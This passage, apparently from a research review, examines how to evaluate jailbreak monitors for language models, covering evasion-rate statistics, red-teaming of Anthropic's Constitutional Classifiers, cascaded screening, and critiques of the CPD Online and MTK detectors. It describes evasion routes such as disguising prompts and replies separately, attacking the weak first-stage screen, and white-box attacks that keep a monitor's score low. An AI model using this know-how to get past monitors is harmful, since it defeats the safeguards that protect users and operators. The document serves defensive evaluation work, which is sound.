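With no evasions in 300 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the attack's evasion rate is below about 1%. With three evasions, that upper limit rises to about 2.6%. These limits apply only to the attack tested, and a different attack on the same monitor could succeed every time.

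A rate of 1% offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. Over $k$ independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

which is 63% for 100 tries at 1%. To keep it below 5%, the rate per try would have to be about 0.05%, and showing that takes about 5,800 attempts without an evasion. In general, a tester needs about 58 times as many clean attempts as the attacker will get tries.

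These calculations assume that one try has no effect on the next, but real attackers learn from earlier tries. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 0.1% on each of the first ten tries and doubles after every ten. A tester who stopped each search after ten tries would measure a success rate of 0.1% per try and predict a 9.5% chance of success over 100 tries. The attacker's real chance would be 27% after 50 tries and almost 100% after 100.

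Retries can also help an attacker less than the formula predicts. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen request 100 times still gives only a 1% chance of success.

A tester can allow for both effects by treating a whole search as one attempt. The attacker gets the full budget on each of 300 requests, and the tester counts the requests on which any try succeeded. Zero successes would put the success rate for complete searches below about 1%. This takes many more queries, about 77 million for 300 GCG searches, but it measures the rate the operator wants to know.

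Attackers also carry what they learn from one request to the next. Once an attacker has a method that works on most requests, counting requests separately makes little sense. A credible claim would instead report how many attackers find such a method and how long it takes them.

### Red-teaming of deployed classifiers

The most extensive tests of this kind come from Anthropic, and they show how much of a robustness claim a well-funded developer can support. They provide no direct evidence about monitors that use perplexity or entropy, because Anthropic's deployed monitors are trained classifiers that judge whether a conversation contains forbidden content.

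Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the model writes them. They generated synthetic training examples from written rules about what to allow and forbid. To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the prize was up to \$15,000.

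According to Anthropic, 183 people took part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total; the paper's central estimate is 4,720. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with about as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a method that works on only some of the questions would also be worrying. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps, so partial answers add much less danger. That seems reasonable for building a weapon, but not for harms that need only one answer. Reporting how many questions the model answered under each attack would address both concerns, and the limit of six is more informative than the absence of a universal jailbreak.

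If we treat the 183 participants as independent attempts, the result puts the share of similar people who would find a universal jailbreak below 1.6%. The chance that at least one of another 100 people would succeed could still be as high as 80%. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, who found weaknesses after five days. Of 339 active participants, four passed all eight levels, and one found what Anthropic judged to be a true universal jailbreak.

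The 2025 paper reports strong evidence of robustness for one system and an acceptable false positive rate for a different one. The prototype that the 183 people attacked refused far too many harmless requests to be deployed. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It stopped over 95% of a set of jailbreaks kept out of its training, compared with 14% without classifiers, but this was an automated test on fixed attacks.

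Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, come closer to testing both on one system. They found that attackers could evade the earlier design, which classified prompts and replies separately, by disguising either one to look harmless on its own. Their replacement classifies each reply together with its prompt. They also tried a two-stage version, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

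The table shows what paid red-teamers found. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, in at least half the detail |
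| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, in at least half the detail |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in similar detail to an unguarded model |

The new design is probably better, but the evidence is weaker than the number of queries makes it look. If the first two systems were equally robust, a gap at least as large as the one between 13 and 2 would arise by chance about one time in four. The rate per query is also not a joint evasion rate, because most queries are steps in a search rather than finished attacks.

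The bottom row shows that a clean red-teaming result doesn't prove that a system has no universal jailbreaks. Paid red-teamers in the bounty programme found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final system replaces the small first classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model's internal state. The model has already computed that state, so the probe adds almost no computation. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and some of those were presumably real attacks, so the FPR can't be much higher than that. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier in the table. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

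This is the most complete claim for any of the monitors discussed so far, because the FPR and the red-teaming results belong to the same system and the FPR comes from real users. The limit on $p$ is still loose. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, 1,700 hours without one implies a rate below about one per 570 hours, so the test can't rule out that ten people working full time would find one in seven or eight working days. The test also covers only one subject area, and Anthropic ran it on its own system.

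### Weak signals as one layer

A monitor that fails against a determined attacker can still be worth running, mainly because it needs little extra computation. Perplexity, entropy and linear probes reuse numbers the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining probes with separate classifiers worked better than either alone on a fixed set of jailbreaks, apparently because the two detect different things.

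Even a monitor that attackers can evade may make attacks harder or less useful. Boreiko and colleagues needed about seven times as much compute to attack a model with a windowed perplexity filter as to attack one without it. Disguising a prompt can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks on their earlier classifiers to harmless, difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. They warn that this gap suggests attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

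A monitor that is far too weak to block individual prompts can also help identify accounts that attack repeatedly. Suppose a monitor catches 20% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the operator reviews any account with eight or more alarms in 100 prompts. If alarms are independent, a user who sends 100 attacks will almost certainly be reviewed, compared with about one in 120,000 users who send 100 harmless prompts.

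For some ordinary users, however, false alarms are not independent. A perplexity filter that rejects most Finnish prompts will repeatedly flag a Finnish speaker, whose account will then look like an attacker's. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false alarms separately by language and subject, and pairing CPD Online with a classifier that judges meaning. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts or practise on a copy of the system.

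The effect of a weak signal on overall protection depends on how the operator connects it to the stronger monitor. Let $t_1$ be the weak monitor's TPR and $t_2$ the strong one's. If both read everything and either can raise an alarm, the combined TPR $t$ is at least as high as the better one's:

$$\max(t_1, t_2) \le t \le \min(1,\, t_1 + t_2)$$

The cost is extra false alarms, up to the sum of the two FPRs. If the strong monitor runs only on prompts that the weak one flags, the limits are

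$$\max(0,\, t_1 + t_2 - 1) \le t \le \min(t_1, t_2)$$

The second arrangement uses less compute, but an attacker needs to evade only one of the two monitors and will choose the easier one. If an attack gets past the weak monitor 90% of the time, the system catches at most 10% of attempts, even if the strong monitor alone would have caught 85%.

The screen can cause only a small loss in detection when attacks aren't designed to evade it. Using CPD Online to decide when to call the second version of LLaMA Guard reduced calls by 34% and lowered the share of attacks caught from 67% to 65%. With the first version, the share of alarms that were real attacks rose from 77% to 81%, because the screen removed some of the guard's false alarms. The main risk of using the screen this way is that an attacker could target it, and nobody has measured how much detection would fall in that case.

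These objections don't rule out screening in general. Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks. They could accept more false positives because the first stage only passes flagged prompts to the second. Their red-teamers then attacked the whole system, so any weakness in the screen counted against the result. The two-stage version had about the same rate of high-risk attacks per query as the single classifier, although with counts of only five and two, the true rates could differ substantially.

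An operator can also send a random share of unflagged prompts to the strong monitor. If the share is 10% and the strong monitor catches 85% of attacks, it will catch 8.5% of the attempts that evade the screen. Over 20 such attempts, the chance of at least one alarm is 83%. Random checks are therefore useful mainly against people who need many answers, because someone who needs only one will probably not be caught.

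A claim about a layered defence should cover the whole system, because a test of the classifier alone would miss errors in the surrounding software. In the bounty programme for the prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

### CPD Online and MTK against the form

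| Part of the claim | CPD Online | MTK |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | None of CPD Online; some attacks target perplexity or LLaMA Guard | Everything about the model and the monitor |
| Queries and computing | No limit given | 1,000 optimisation steps in each of 27 settings; no limit on retries |
| Joint evasion rate | Not measured | Estimated at 0.19 or less by multiplying two rates |
| FPR | 18–29%, on harmless prompts from public datasets | About 5% on curated instructions; 12–27% on real users' prompts |

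The evidence for CPD Online supports only the static claim that it catches roughly 85% of attacks from a few known algorithms while flagging at least about a fifth of harmless prompts. The 85% is a share of attack prompts, not of harmful answers.

In a smaller test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced the harmless prompts with ones of higher perplexity and reset the threshold each time. As the target perplexity rose to three times its original level, CPD Online's FPR fell from 29% to 18%, with almost no change in TPR, while the FPR of windowed perplexity rose from 37% to 99%. CPD Online may therefore work better than a perplexity filter on traffic with a lot of unusual text. But because the threshold was reset for each set of prompts, the test doesn't show what would happen if the traffic changed while the monitor was running.

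CPD Online also helps locate an attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, every alarm on an attack prompt fell inside the added string, whereas windowed perplexity often flagged text that straddled its boundary. A reviewer or a second monitor could use the alarm's location to focus on the suspicious part.

To support a robustness claim, evaluators would first have to set the threshold on real users' prompts, at an FPR the operator could accept. They would then have to test the monitor against an attack that tries to keep the running sum low. A white-box attacker who knows the system prompt that sets the baseline can compute the sum exactly from the model's next-token probabilities. Keeping the system prompt secret probably wouldn't help much, because lower entropy reduces the sum whatever the baseline is. If the operator planned to use CPD Online as a screen, the attack would have to target the screen and the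 guard together.

MTK has much better evidence on the attacker's knowledge, since Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything. But the 0.19 figure is the product of two rates, and in one setting the true joint rate could have been as high as 38%.

The number of attacks behind each figure may also be small. Of the 19 TPRs below 100% in that set of tests, 16 match a whole number divided by 21 to two decimal places, such as 16/21 for 0.76. This suggests that each setting used about 21 prompts, although the paper describes 500 attacks for its comparison with other monitors. If 0.76 means 16 out of 21, the true TPR could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 92%.

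The claim would also need a limit on retries, which an operator can't enforce against a white-box attacker who tests prompts in private.

Zhang and colleagues report that MTK flagged 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 55% for SelfDefend, a monitor that asks a separate language model to assess each prompt. But MTK's stored examples included 200 prompts from the same benchmark, and the selection left out any that the guarded model refused. The false positive rate could be higher for unfamiliar questions from people such as nurses or locksmiths.

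The adaptive tests also used thresholds set on curated instructions. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts cut MTK's average TPR against static attacks on Llama-2 by about two-fifths. If its TPR against adaptive attacks fell by the same proportion, from 76% to about 45%, the estimated joint evasion rate in the main Llama-2 test would rise from 0.17 to about 0.40. That is only a guess, but Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so it should be possible to measure the rate. The new test would set the threshold on real users' prompts, count joint evasions directly, and include search methods that don't depend on gradients.
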